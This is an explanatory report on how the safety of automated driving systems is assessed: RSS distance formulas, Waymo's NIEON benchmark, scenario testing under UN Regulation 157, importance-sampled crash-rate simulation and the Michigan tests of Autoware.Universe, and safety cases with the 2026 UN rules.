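d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is the least braking it will apply, and B is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is the distance it then takes to stop, and the last is the front car's stopping distance, which reduces the gap needed. If the result is negative, any distance is safe.

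If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second and then brakes at 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum distance between them is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers that distance in about 2.8 seconds.

Most of that distance comes from assuming that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front one. With guaranteed rear braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4, the rear car would need 36 metres, and with both cars braking at 8 m/s² it would need 26. At 60 km/h, the original values give 44 metres, while Regulation 157 requires 26.7. The theorem holds for any of these values, so its proof can't show which are right. Assuming harder braking by the front car protects against more cases, but it also requires longer gaps, which other drivers will fill.

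If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make the "proper response", in this case braking with at least the guaranteed force once the response time is over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other. The theorem has an advantage over testing because it covers all possible speeds and distances, whereas the 100 million cases in the earlier example would only sample them.

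### What a proof of compliance leaves open

The proof takes the speeds and distances as given, but a real car has to measure them. If the car's sensors report the front vehicle at 20 m/s when its true speed is 18, the car calculates a safe distance of 56.5 metres when it needs 61. If the sensors miss the vehicle, the car calculates no distance to it and can drive into it while complying with every rule according to its own records. Knowing that the planning software obeys RSS does not help an assessor estimate how often the sensors make such errors.

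A supporter can reply that no proof about driving decisions could cover perception, and that dividing the problem is useful because testers who no longer have to check whether the software keeps the right distance can concentrate on whether it detects the car in front. This is a persuasive argument for dividing the work, but it leaves perception, the harder part, to testing.

The proof also depends on its physical assumptions. On a slippery road, the rear car might brake at only 3 m/s² and would then need 77 metres. The verification in *Slow Down, Move Over* analyses each driving situation separately and assumes that a car stops completely before it changes between forward and reverse.

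Another objection is that RSS aims to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, which is different from guaranteeing that it will not be in one, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a "driving utopia" without collisions if everyone follows the rules, but on real roads some drivers break them.

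In the running cut-in, RSS with the example values would require 54 metres between the two cars, but the driver who cuts in leaves 11. The automated car must then make the proper response. In the worst case the rules allow, it accelerates for a second and then brakes at 4 m/s². It would need a gap of 13.7 metres to avoid a collision this way, so it hits the other car. The driver who cut in is responsible under RSS, but the ADS fails under Regulation 157 because the collision was preventable.

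Defenders of RSS reply that nobody can promise to avoid collisions that other people cause, since a car might cut in with a gap of half a metre. RSS sets a minimum response, and developers can build a car that brakes sooner and harder. But passengers can be injured even when their car is not at fault, so a regulator who wants to reduce injuries also needs a standard for avoiding collisions caused by other people's mistakes.

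### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has such a standard for its own vehicles. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions a comparison with a simulated reference agent based on human driving data, and Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, published the method in detail two years later. The tests cover only situations where another road user does something surprising and the Waymo vehicle has to respond urgently. Other parts of Waymo's safety programme cover sensor failures and the vehicle's own mistakes in ordinary driving.

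The reference driver, which Waymo calls NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is never drunk, tired or looking away. Its response time comes from data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road, and depends on how suddenly the conflict develops. In each scenario, Waymo simulates the driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, though a human would have to choose without knowing the outcomes.

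No real driver is always this attentive. When the NIEON model replaced the driver who had to respond in reconstructions of real fatal collisions, it prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk. This result indicates that the benchmark is demanding, but it doesn't measure how Waymo's cars perform. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a simplification and that applying it sometimes takes expert judgement.

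To pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5% in a crash between vehicles, 10% for a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or 1.5% for a child on foot. The software must meet both criteria within each group of similar scenarios, such as vehicles crossing its path, as well as for vehicles overall and for pedestrians and cyclists overall. This prevents good results with cars from offsetting bad results with cyclists. The software does not have to beat NIEON in every case.

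Waymo also checks whether the test separates good driving from bad. The engineers change the model driver's response time in steps and see whether slower versions fail significantly more often. If they don't, most scenarios in that group are either too easy or impossible, and the engineers add others. The authorities that apply Regulation 157 select cases by difficulty for a similar reason, but they have no comparable statistical check.

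When Waymo expanded from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it started with its existing scenarios and looked for what would be different on the new streets. Its recordings there showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in the suburbs. In San Francisco, groups of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely. Fast scooter and skateboard riders close to the car were 17 times as frequent in the two new areas. The engineers then staged new scenarios on a track, including a pedestrian who breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider who suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and a person who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

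Waymo runs the assessment in simulation, mostly with sensor data from the track. The perception software therefore has to process realistic input, which is an advantage over tests in which it is given the position of everything around it. To check the simulation, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software before each launch. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track does. The vehicle keeps driving even if it is going to hit something, so these checks use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo relies more on the simulator for high-speed conflicts with other vehicles.

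All of this evidence comes from the developer. Waymo wrote the scenarios, built the model driver, chose how strict to make it and ran the simulations. Waymo published its method, so others can criticise it. For example, the collision count leaves out impacts to the rear of the Waymo vehicle, and the tests do not estimate the risk that the vehicle's evasive manoeuvre will cause other road users to run into it. But outsiders can't repeat the test without the scenarios and the software. The results also do not give a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur.

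### Situations and combinations that the list leaves out

Regulation 157 is most specific about three situations on roads without pedestrians. The original text, in the copy on Lexploria, required the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver in conditions that its collision paragraphs did not specify. The amended text states that a system might not avoid collisions in all other conditions, but forbids it to switch off or change its strategy unreasonably. Authorities can also examine extra situations, such as faded lane markings, a police officer directing traffic or a driver coming the wrong way, and may accept simulation or documents for these instead of a physical test.

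When a test vehicle meets a conflict that Waymo's database lacks, engineers add scenarios to represent it. Kusano and colleagues say that, with over ten years of road testing, the database "converges to a representative set". New entries may plausibly become rarer, but this would also happen if the database had captured all the common dangers and few of the rare ones. The old software studies found a similar pattern, in which testing exposed the frequent faults first. Waymo uses other methods, including simulated deployments, to search for entirely unknown situations.

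Even for a listed situation, testers can't try every combination of parameters. Waymo picks representative cases, a strategy ISO 34502 also suggests. For example, Waymo's engineers assume that a car pulling out of a driveway into the nearest lane will produce much the same result on a five-lane road as on a two-lane road, but they do vary parked cars that block the view.

Such choices rely on human judgement about what makes one situation different from another. That judgement is good for the physics of a collision but less reliable for software that learned to recognise objects from examples. The colour of a vehicle against a low sun, for instance, might affect the software more than an engineer would guess.

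Some failures appear only when several conditions occur together. Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations, but covering every pair of values takes at most 1,500 tests. Those tests would expose a system that fails with motorcycles on wet roads, but could easily miss one that fails only when it is also dusk.

In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise scenario tests in simulation for concentrating on avoiding collisions and neglecting the quality of driving as a whole. They propose criteria that would apply both to single scenarios and to a vehicle's overall behaviour.

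The University of Michigan team has begun to measure how close a vehicle comes to a collision in the tests it passes. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues reported that Autoware.Universe drove 36 cut-in cases three times each without a collision. Of the 108 runs, 98 fell into the most cautious of five categories, which a pass-or-fail result would not have shown. The software had failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases in the team's earlier licence-style test, but the cases were different, so the two results do not show how much it improved.

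### Developers who know the test

As with a licence-style test, developers can tune their software to scenarios they know in advance. This is harmless, even desirable, if the software improves in every similar situation, but it is a problem if the car learns to handle a dummy crossing from the right at 5 km/h and gets no better at handling children. Regulation 157 carries this risk because its formulas are public and software for its second driver model is free to download. One carmaker has already derived its own logical scenarios from the regulation, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025).

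The regulation's main defence is to publish the types of scenario but not the exact cases. The approval authority chooses the speeds, positions and targets for each test. It must include some "difficult" cases, which for the first driver model are those where braking at less than 5 m/s² would not be enough. It must also include some cases in which a collision is unavoidable, and it may add further tests anywhere within the ODD. The pass criteria apply to any combination of values for which the system is designed, so a maker can't argue that an unexpected speed was unfair.

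Testing with values the developer doesn't know in advance works well against memorised cases, because to be sure of passing a cut-in, the developer has to make the car good at cut-ins in general. But the developer still knows that there will be a cut-in, and may neglect situations that never appear in a test. Keeping whole scenario types secret would address this, but would make the tests less fair and open. The regulation requires authorities to record the values they used so that others can repeat the test, and a scenario type would be much less secret once a manufacturer had failed it.

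Waymo writes both its software and its scenario tests, so it can tune the software to pass them even though the scenarios are largely unpublished. Hidden tests written by an independent body would be a better safeguard.

Another remedy is to have a computer generate new cases for every test. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates hostile behaviour by another vehicle and applies Regulation 157's second driver model, with the official values. A reference driver is especially useful here because a program free to attack the car under test can always cause a crash by swerving into it from half a metre away, and such a crash is not evidence of how well the car drives.

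## Estimating crash rates in simulation

In principle, a traffic simulation can give a crash rate for an automated driving system (ADS). Engineers fill a virtual town or motorway with simulated drivers who behave like real ones, let the ADS drive among them, and measure its crashes per mile. Scenario tests can't give a crash rate, because the testers decide how often each situation comes up.

Estimating a rate also avoids the need to define correct driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that was correct depends on how much it endangered other people, and on exceptions that may be unwritten. The researchers instead measure danger, for example by the shortest time to collision during a drive, and estimate how often that time falls below a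 safe limit in normal traffic.

### Why plain simulation is slow

Simulated driving hurts nobody, but dangerous moments are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as on real roads. An ADS that would crash once in a million road miles will also crash about once in a million miles in an accurate simulation. Engineers who simply run the simulation and count crashes therefore need as many simulated miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated for road tests.

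Measuring a crash rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes in simulation, just as it does on the road. At one crash per million miles, the simulation would have to cover about 96 million miles.

Large companies can simulate billions of miles of driving. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, put Waymo's simulated total at 15 billion miles. That is more than the 8.8 billion miles RAND calculated would be needed to measure a human-level death rate. But Waymo took years to reach that total, and an assessor might want billions of miles for each new version of the software.

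### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations much more common in the test than on the road, then corrects the crash count for the change. Suppose an ADS is in danger only when another car cuts in with a very short gap. Drivers do this once in 100,000 miles, and the ADS then crashes one time in ten, so its crash rate is one per million miles. The testers make the simulated drivers cut in like this every 10 miles. The ADS still crashes one time in ten, so it now crashes once every 100 miles.

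Short-gap cut-ins are 10,000 times as common in the test as on the road, so the testers count each crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. The test produces 96 crashes in about 9,600 miles. After weighting, those crashes add up to 0.0096, and dividing by 9,600 miles gives one crash per million miles, the correct rate. Plain simulation would have taken 96 million miles to estimate the rate as precisely.

The same correction works for any mixture of situations. Let x stand for everything the surrounding traffic does during a simulated drive, P(x) for its probability in natural traffic, and q(x) for its probability in the test. Then

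P(crash) = Σ P(crash | x) × P(x) = Σ P(crash | x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

where both sums run over every possible x. They are equal because q(x) cancels. Plain simulation draws drives from natural traffic and counts the crashes. Importance sampling draws them from the altered traffic and counts each crash as P(x)/q(x) of a crash. This ratio is the crash's weight, which was 1/10,000 in the example.

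The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) if the test can produce every natural situation that could lead to a crash. In symbols, q(x) must be above zero wherever P(crash | x) × P(x) is. For the estimate to hold on real roads, P(x) must also match how often each situation occurs there. If drivers made short-gap cut-ins twice as often as the testers believed, the estimate would be half the true crash rate, however many miles they simulated.

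Importance sampling works well only if the testers have a good idea of which situations cause crashes, because even an unbiased estimate can mislead. Suppose the same ADS has another crash per million miles because of drivers who run red lights, and the testers leave those drivers at their natural frequency. The true rate is now two per million miles, but a test of 9,600 miles has only about a 1% chance of including a red-light crash. If it doesn't include one, the testers will report about one crash per million miles and believe they are within 20% of the true rate. If it does, that crash has a weight of 1 and pushes the estimate above 100 per million. The estimates average two per million over many tests, but almost none of them is close to that figure.

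### From single cut-ins to whole journeys

Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied importance sampling to cut-ins in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), and called the method accelerated evaluation. (This is a different Zhao from the one who worked on Bayesian mileage estimates.) Instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had recorded 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles. The researchers used the 173,692 in which the gap was closing to model how drivers cut in. They then skewed the model towards riskier cut-ins, using a search procedure to find the most efficient amount of skew.

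For a modelled automated vehicle, they report that 1,000 miles of accelerated driving contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million ordinary miles, a speed-up of 2,000 to 20,000 times. The method also accounts for how likely each case is, unlike a search for the worst possible case.

A cut-in lasts a few seconds and involves one other car, but on a whole journey many cars make decisions every second. Each crash is weighted by the product of the probability ratios for every decision the testers have altered. With hundreds of ratios, most products are close to zero and a few are enormous, so a handful of runs can determine the estimate. Feng and colleagues cite a proof that importance sampling becomes exponentially less efficient as the number of altered variables grows.

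Their solution is to alter very few decisions. This is possible because most crashes involve few vehicles. In 2018, about 91.5% of fatal injuries in American traffic crashes occurred in crashes of only one or two vehicles. For each second of simulated driving, their program does the following:

1. For every vehicle near the ADS, it looks up how likely each possible manoeuvre is in recorded human driving.
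2. It multiplies that probability by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash with the ADS. The result is the manoeuvre's criticality.
3. It selects the vehicle with the highest total criticality. If no nearby vehicle poses a danger, all of them drive naturally.
4. With probability ε, it draws the selected vehicle's manoeuvre from natural driving. Otherwise it draws one in proportion to criticality. All other vehicles drive naturally.
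5. It records the ratio of the manoeuvre's natural probability to its probability in the test, for use in the weight if a crash follows.

The estimate is unbiased because ε is above zero, which keeps every natural manoeuvre possible. With ε at 0.5, no single ratio can exceed 2. Testers don't know how the ADS will react, so they estimate the chances of a crash using simple driver models as stand-ins. An inaccurate stand-in makes the test take longer but doesn't bias the estimate. But if the stand-in leaves out a whole type of danger, the red-light problem can recur.

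Feng and colleagues tried this with two vehicles on a simulated highway. One followed standard driver models and the other had learned to drive by trial and error. The program altered fewer than 2% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres. The table shows the driving distance needed to estimate each vehicle's crash rate to within 30%, converted from the number of 400-metre tests.

| | Standard driver models | Trained by trial and error |
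|---|---|---|
| Average distance between crashes | 513,000 miles | 1.54 million miles |
| Distance needed in natural traffic | 10.9 million miles | 35 million miles |
| Distance needed in adversarial traffic | 21,700 miles | 5,800 miles |
| Speed-up | About 500 times | About 6,000 times |

Human drivers on American highways average 479,000 miles between crashes, so the method worked on vehicles at least as safe as people. The researchers also ran the simulation with natural traffic for long enough to count crashes directly. For the trained vehicle, the weighted results matched this count to within the 30% margin for all five types of crash. The match shows that the weighting is right for this simulated highway, but not that the highway resembles a real one.

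The speed-up also varies across the reported experiments, some of which used different values of ε. The trained vehicle needed from about 2,300 to 23,200 tests in adversarial traffic.

### The curse of rarity

In more complicated traffic, the simulated drivers need neural networks to learn when a manoeuvre would endanger the ADS. But crashes are as rare in the training data as they are in testing. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains that the events that matter are so rare that most of the data contain almost no information about them. Developers who train the ADS itself also face this problem, because the ADS produces fewer dangerous events to learn from as it gets safer.

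The uneventful data also add noise. Training uses a batch of examples to estimate how a neural network should change. Suppose only one example in a million is safety-critical and the rest contribute nothing useful on average. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng show that the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times as large as it would be if training ignored the uneventful examples.

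In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this idea to train simulated drivers. They removed the long stretches of normal driving from the training data. According to Mcity, this left dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. The team reports that testing an ADS in the resulting traffic can be 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing it in natural traffic.

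In an earlier version of their article, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that a network needs data from both crashes and near misses, so that it can learn from the vehicle's successes as well as its failures.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

The University of Michigan team used adversarial traffic in its Driving Intelligence Test, the companion to its licence-style test. Liu and colleagues built a virtual copy of the Mcity track, with three roundabouts and six intersections controlled by traffic lights, and filled it with simulated cars.

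The standard formulas for simulated drivers never produce a crash, so the researchers added human error by making the drivers sometimes briefly fail to notice another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. They adjusted the probability of these lapses to fit Michigan's crash records from 2016 to 2021. The simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. This close match is not an independent check of the simulation, because the researchers used the same records to set the probability of lapses.

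Autoware.Universe, the open-source system that had failed the licence-style test, then drove about 3,500 laps. The traffic varied randomly from lap to lap, which makes it hard for a developer to prepare for particular encounters. The simulation program multiplied the probability of a predicted collision by 3,000, up to a cap of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere, and then weighted the crashes to correct for this. The tests took around 936 hours on cloud servers.

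Autoware.Universe's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. That ratio is probably somewhat too high, because the simulated rate includes collisions at under 5 miles per hour, many of which human drivers would never report. But even if Michigan's records missed half of all crashes, the ratio would still be about 500.

Autoware.Universe's crash rate is so high that importance sampling was hardly needed to estimate it. At three crashes per thousand miles, plain simulation could estimate the rate to within 20% in about 32,000 miles, compared with about 32 million miles for a system as safe as human drivers. The result is therefore convincing evidence that Autoware.Universe is unsafe, but it is not a demanding test of importance sampling.

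The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one of the roundabouts, another car sometimes edged slightly into Autoware.Universe's path as it entered. Planning a new route around the car triggered an error that left the software stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so a scenario test with a few fixed positions could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

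Yet this fault did not count towards the crash rate, because the researchers excluded laps on which the vehicle got stuck. On a real roundabout, a stationary car might well cause a crash.

Another fault appeared when Autoware.Universe stopped in the middle of a left turn at a green light. Its prediction software did not take traffic lights into account, so it predicted that a car facing a red light on the crossing road would drive straight through.

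### What the estimate depends on

A simulated crash rate is reliable only if the traffic model is realistic. In the Michigan test, the simulation matched the number, types and locations of human drivers' crashes, but there was no real data to check its traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights. A model can produce the right number of crashes from the wrong mix of causes, such as too many inattentive drivers and too few who speed. An ADS that handles inattentive drivers well would then look safer than it is.

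In an earlier study, from 2021, Feng and colleagues compared several versions of standard driver models with recorded highway driving and found the models' distributions of speeds and gaps "significantly abnormal and unnatural". One of these models, the Intelligent Driver Model, controls how cars follow each other in the 2025 test. The added lapses make its crashes more realistic, but they don't show that its ordinary driving is realistic. Liu and Feng warn that an inaccurate simulation can either overstate or understate safety. Simulating more miles will not reduce this kind of error, and the statistical margin of error does not include it.

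As in the licence-style test, the researchers bypassed the perception software, so they measured only the planning software's crash rate. Liu and colleagues suggest adding software that generates realistic camera images and other sensor data. Testers would then have to show that the ADS makes the same mistakes with artificial images as with real ones.

Importance sampling also cannot produce dangers that the traffic model lacks. It makes rare events more frequent, but an event with zero probability still never happens. In the 2021 highway model, for example, no driver could brake harder than 4 m/s², about half as hard as in an emergency stop, so the ADS would never have to react to a car ahead making a full emergency stop, however long the simulation ran. Likewise, a mattress falling off a car roof or a police officer waving traffic through a red light will never appear in a simulation unless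 someone adds it to the model.

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that recorded driving data often contain only typical behaviour. They model drivers as people who make imperfect decisions, and use the model to estimate the probability of rare events and generate new situations. This can add dangers missing from the recordings, but their estimated frequencies depend on a theory of how people make mistakes, which is hard to check for the rarest mistakes.

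### Comparing simulation with the track

Liu and colleagues also repeated the Driving Intelligence Test with a real car. They installed Autoware.Universe in a Lincoln MKZ and tested it on the Mcity track with no other real vehicles present. A computer simulated the surrounding traffic and sent the virtual cars' positions to the Lincoln's software, which treated them as real. On one lap, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still collided with it in the simulation.

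The researchers report that the Lincoln had a variety of crashes over several laps, consistent with the simulation. They do not give a crash rate for the track, so it is unclear how closely the results matched. The comparison tests whether a real car brakes and steers as the simulator assumes, but the traffic was simulated in both cases, and the researchers again bypassed the perception software. If the simulated drivers were unrealistic, both sets of results could be wrong even if they matched.

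*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that can surround the vehicle under test with both virtual and physical cars. When the vehicle handles the traffic well, the program makes the cars around it more aggressive. This is an efficient way to find the point at which an ADS fails. To turn the failures into a crash rate, the testers would have to know how often real drivers behave that aggressively and weight the failures by that frequency.

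Waymo's track checks, which require the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the real car, have a similar limit. They can show that a simulated response to a particular cut-in is realistic, but they don't measure how often such cut-ins happen.

The most direct way to check a crash rate predicted in simulation would be to compare it with the same software's crash rate on public roads. For Autoware.Universe, a few thousand miles might be enough, but letting a car with that predicted crash rate drive among the public would be reckless. For an ADS as safe as human drivers, measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 32 million miles on the road with no significant change to the software.

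## Safety cases and the rules regulators adopted

Scenario tests, simulations and road miles each provide only partial evidence of safety, so regulators have turned to the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In June 2026, governments meeting at the United Nations adopted global rules for automated driving systems (ADS) that rely heavily on safety cases.

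### A small example

The maker starts by listing what could go wrong. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering company, considered collisions and harm to passengers from hard braking, moving doors, fire, electric shock, medical emergencies and assaults on board. A driving test would not show how a driverless shuttle deals with an assault.

For each hazard, the maker states a claim, gathers evidence and gives an argument that connects the two. Suppose a company wants to run a shuttle at up to 30 km/h in one district, and claims that the shuttle will stop for a pedestrian who steps into the road 15 metres ahead. The argument is that the shuttle starts to brake within half a second, during which it travels 4.2 metres. It then brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in another 6.9 metres, for a total of 11.1 metres, which leaves almost 4 metres between it and the pedestrian.

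| Evidence from the company | What an auditor would ask |
|---|---|
| Recordings of 2,000 pedestrians, all recognised in time | Do they include children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothes? |
| 50 stops on a dry track, all at 5 m/s² or more | Does the shuttle also run in the rain? |
| 100 runs towards a dummy without a collision | Did these runs use the software that will carry passengers? |

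Suppose the shuttle runs in the rain, where it can brake at only 3 m/s². It needs 15.7 metres to stop, and hits the pedestrian. The measurements are correct, but the claim is false for part of the operational design domain (ODD). The company could exclude rain from the ODD, or limit the shuttle to 25 km/h on wet roads, where it would stop in 11.5 metres. The auditor can find this error on paper, but more dry tests would not reveal it.

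The recordings of 2,000 pedestrians with no misses also show only that the miss rate is below about one in 670, at 95% confidence. A fleet that met a thousand such pedestrians a month could still miss one or two each month. The auditor would therefore want to know what happens after a miss, for example whether a separate braking system takes over.

An auditor also examines the company and might check whether safety engineers can delay a launch, whether news of near misses reaches the people who maintain the safety case, and who decides whether a software update needs a new safety case.

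### UL 4600

The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, the engineer who doubts that a driving test can show whether a car has good judgement. The standard lists topics that the safety case for an autonomous product must address, such as perception, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people nearby. It also lists common mistakes, so that engineers have to look for flaws in their own argument.

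UL 4600 requires an assessor who is independent of the people who wrote the safety case to check that it covers the required topics and that the evidence supports the claims. The standard does not prescribe a number of test miles, a set of manoeuvres or an acceptable death rate. The company must choose measurements that would show after launch that a claim had become false. The shuttle company might count how often its vehicles stop less than a metre from a pedestrian.

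The standard is voluntary. Another document, BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, gives guidance on how to show that Level 3 and Level 4 systems are safe, from design to monitoring after deployment.

### How the United Nations reached its rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is the UN body in which governments agree on vehicle standards. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the forum began a programme on automated driving in 2015. A framework document in 2019 divided the work between one group to write requirements for the vehicles and another to find ways to check them.

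The same forum produced Regulation 157, with its formulas for a careful driver, but the regulation covered only lane keeping on motorways. France had been arguing since 2017 for rules for all kinds of automated vehicles. IRT SystemX (2020) warned in a paper to the UN's validation group that a focus on private cars on motorways might not be "sufficiently forward looking".

The validation group developed the New Assessment/Test Method. It combines a catalogue of traffic scenarios with five "pillars":

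- simulation
- track tests
- road tests in ordinary traffic
- an audit of the maker's safety processes and documents
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is in service

The method's advantage is that assessors can check one pillar against another. If the shuttle stops in 11 metres in simulation and 14 on the track, the assessor knows not to trust the simulator for braking. But agreement between simulation and track tests is weaker evidence when both are built from the same catalogue, because both will miss whatever it omits. The assessor must then rely on road tests and monitoring to find the omissions.

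Another working group then turned the method into regulations. It held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in the two years before the vote, according to session reports on the *ADS* page (2026) of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

### What the rules require

The maker must first run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January 2026 draft, the system covers development, production and use on the road, and includes regular internal and external audits.

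The maker must then present a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The case must describe the ODD in detail, including the geographic limits, types of road, weather, lighting and other traffic. In their draft guidance, UN experts suggest judging how well the tests cover the ODD by the environment, the system's driving skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. They acknowledge in a footnote, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that none of these is enough alone.

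Makers must also show that their test methods are credible. A late amendment, described by GlobalAutoRegs, requires them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. For tests that involve users, the draft guidance recommends including a range of people like those who will use the system, not only engineers. It encourages makers to explain how they chose the number of participants but sets no minimum.

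The performance requirements are general. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to whatever matters for driving, and try to reduce the severity of a crash that it can't avoid. Sidley notes that the draft contains no objective, numerical performance requirements, so it has nothing like the braking times in Regulation 157.

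The rules distinguish between features that may hand control to a person in the vehicle and features that must operate without relying on anyone to take over. The first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person does not respond, the feature must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop on the shoulder.

After launch, the maker must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle needs a data recorder, which must keep images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a triggering event. Monitoring is meant to cover warning signs as well as crashes. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883,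 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The drivers in those recordings were human, so it still has to be shown that the same signs precede crashes when an ADS is driving.

### Why there are few pass marks

In March 2026 the working group's Japanese co-chair told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) does not record his reasons, but other participants gave theirs.

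Industry associations said the safety-case approach ensures a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), praised the rules for being neutral about the technology and its use. The European Commission had already decided in its 2022 regulation that manufacturers' documents had to supplement the tests because automated systems were so complex.

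The variety of systems is probably the best of these reasons. An authority would learn little about a city shuttle from a fixed examination designed for a motorway lorry, and examiners would need a new examination for every ODD. Flexibility for innovation is a weaker reason, because a good performance test doesn't dictate the technology either. For example, a rule that a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h must stop for a child applies whether the vehicle uses cameras or radar.

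The authority can still run confirmatory tests in situations it chooses within the ODD, at its edge or outside it. Under the draft guidance, it may run these tests in simulation, and the detailed provisions for track tests apply only when someone conducts or requires one. An authority could therefore approve a vehicle after driving it extensively or only a little.

### One text, two legal instruments

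The World Forum adopted nearly the same technical requirements in two forms, which differ in their legal effect.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries that use type approval, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. A country that applies the regulation must recognise approvals granted by the others that apply it, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. This regulation is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

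In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the framework to enter into force within about a month of the vote, but the legal notice gives a later date for the UN Regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation entered the UN's registry on 24 June 2026, with twelve parties in favour, including the United States and China, and three abstentions. Registration does not bring it into force on any country's roads.

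CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that makers feared a vehicle developed for one market could be shut out of others. Mutual recognition solves this problem, but it also makes each audit more important, because a lenient reading of a safety case in one country can put the vehicle on roads in many.

The experts are still working out how to apply the text. They planned to adopt the guidance in March 2027. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements had no matching provision for assessing them and some assessments had no matching requirement. Amendments from a second phase of work are due by January 2029.

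### The rules in Europe, Britain, America and China

The table shows the position in October 2026.

| | Who judges the system | Legal position | Anything like a driving test |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Approval authority | In force since 2022; numbers limited for most uses | Yes, on a track and on public roads |
| United Kingdom | Government, under the 2024 Act | Act passed; main scheme not yet running | None fixed in the Act |
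| United States, federal | The maker | No binding standard for how an ADS drives | No |
| California | State agencies, by permit | In force | No |
| China | Government, by mandatory standard | Published; applies to new types from July 2027 | Probably |

Of the rules regulators have adopted, the EU's include the most recognisable driving test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out track tests of lane keeping, lane changes and collision avoidance, and road tests of how the vehicle responds to road layouts and national traffic rules. It also includes an audit of the manufacturer's management system and documents. ETSC, the road-safety group that called for driving tests in 2016, argued in its feedback on the draft that an audit was not enough to show that a vehicle could follow another country's traffic rules. It wanted authorities to check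 this with driving tests in that country.

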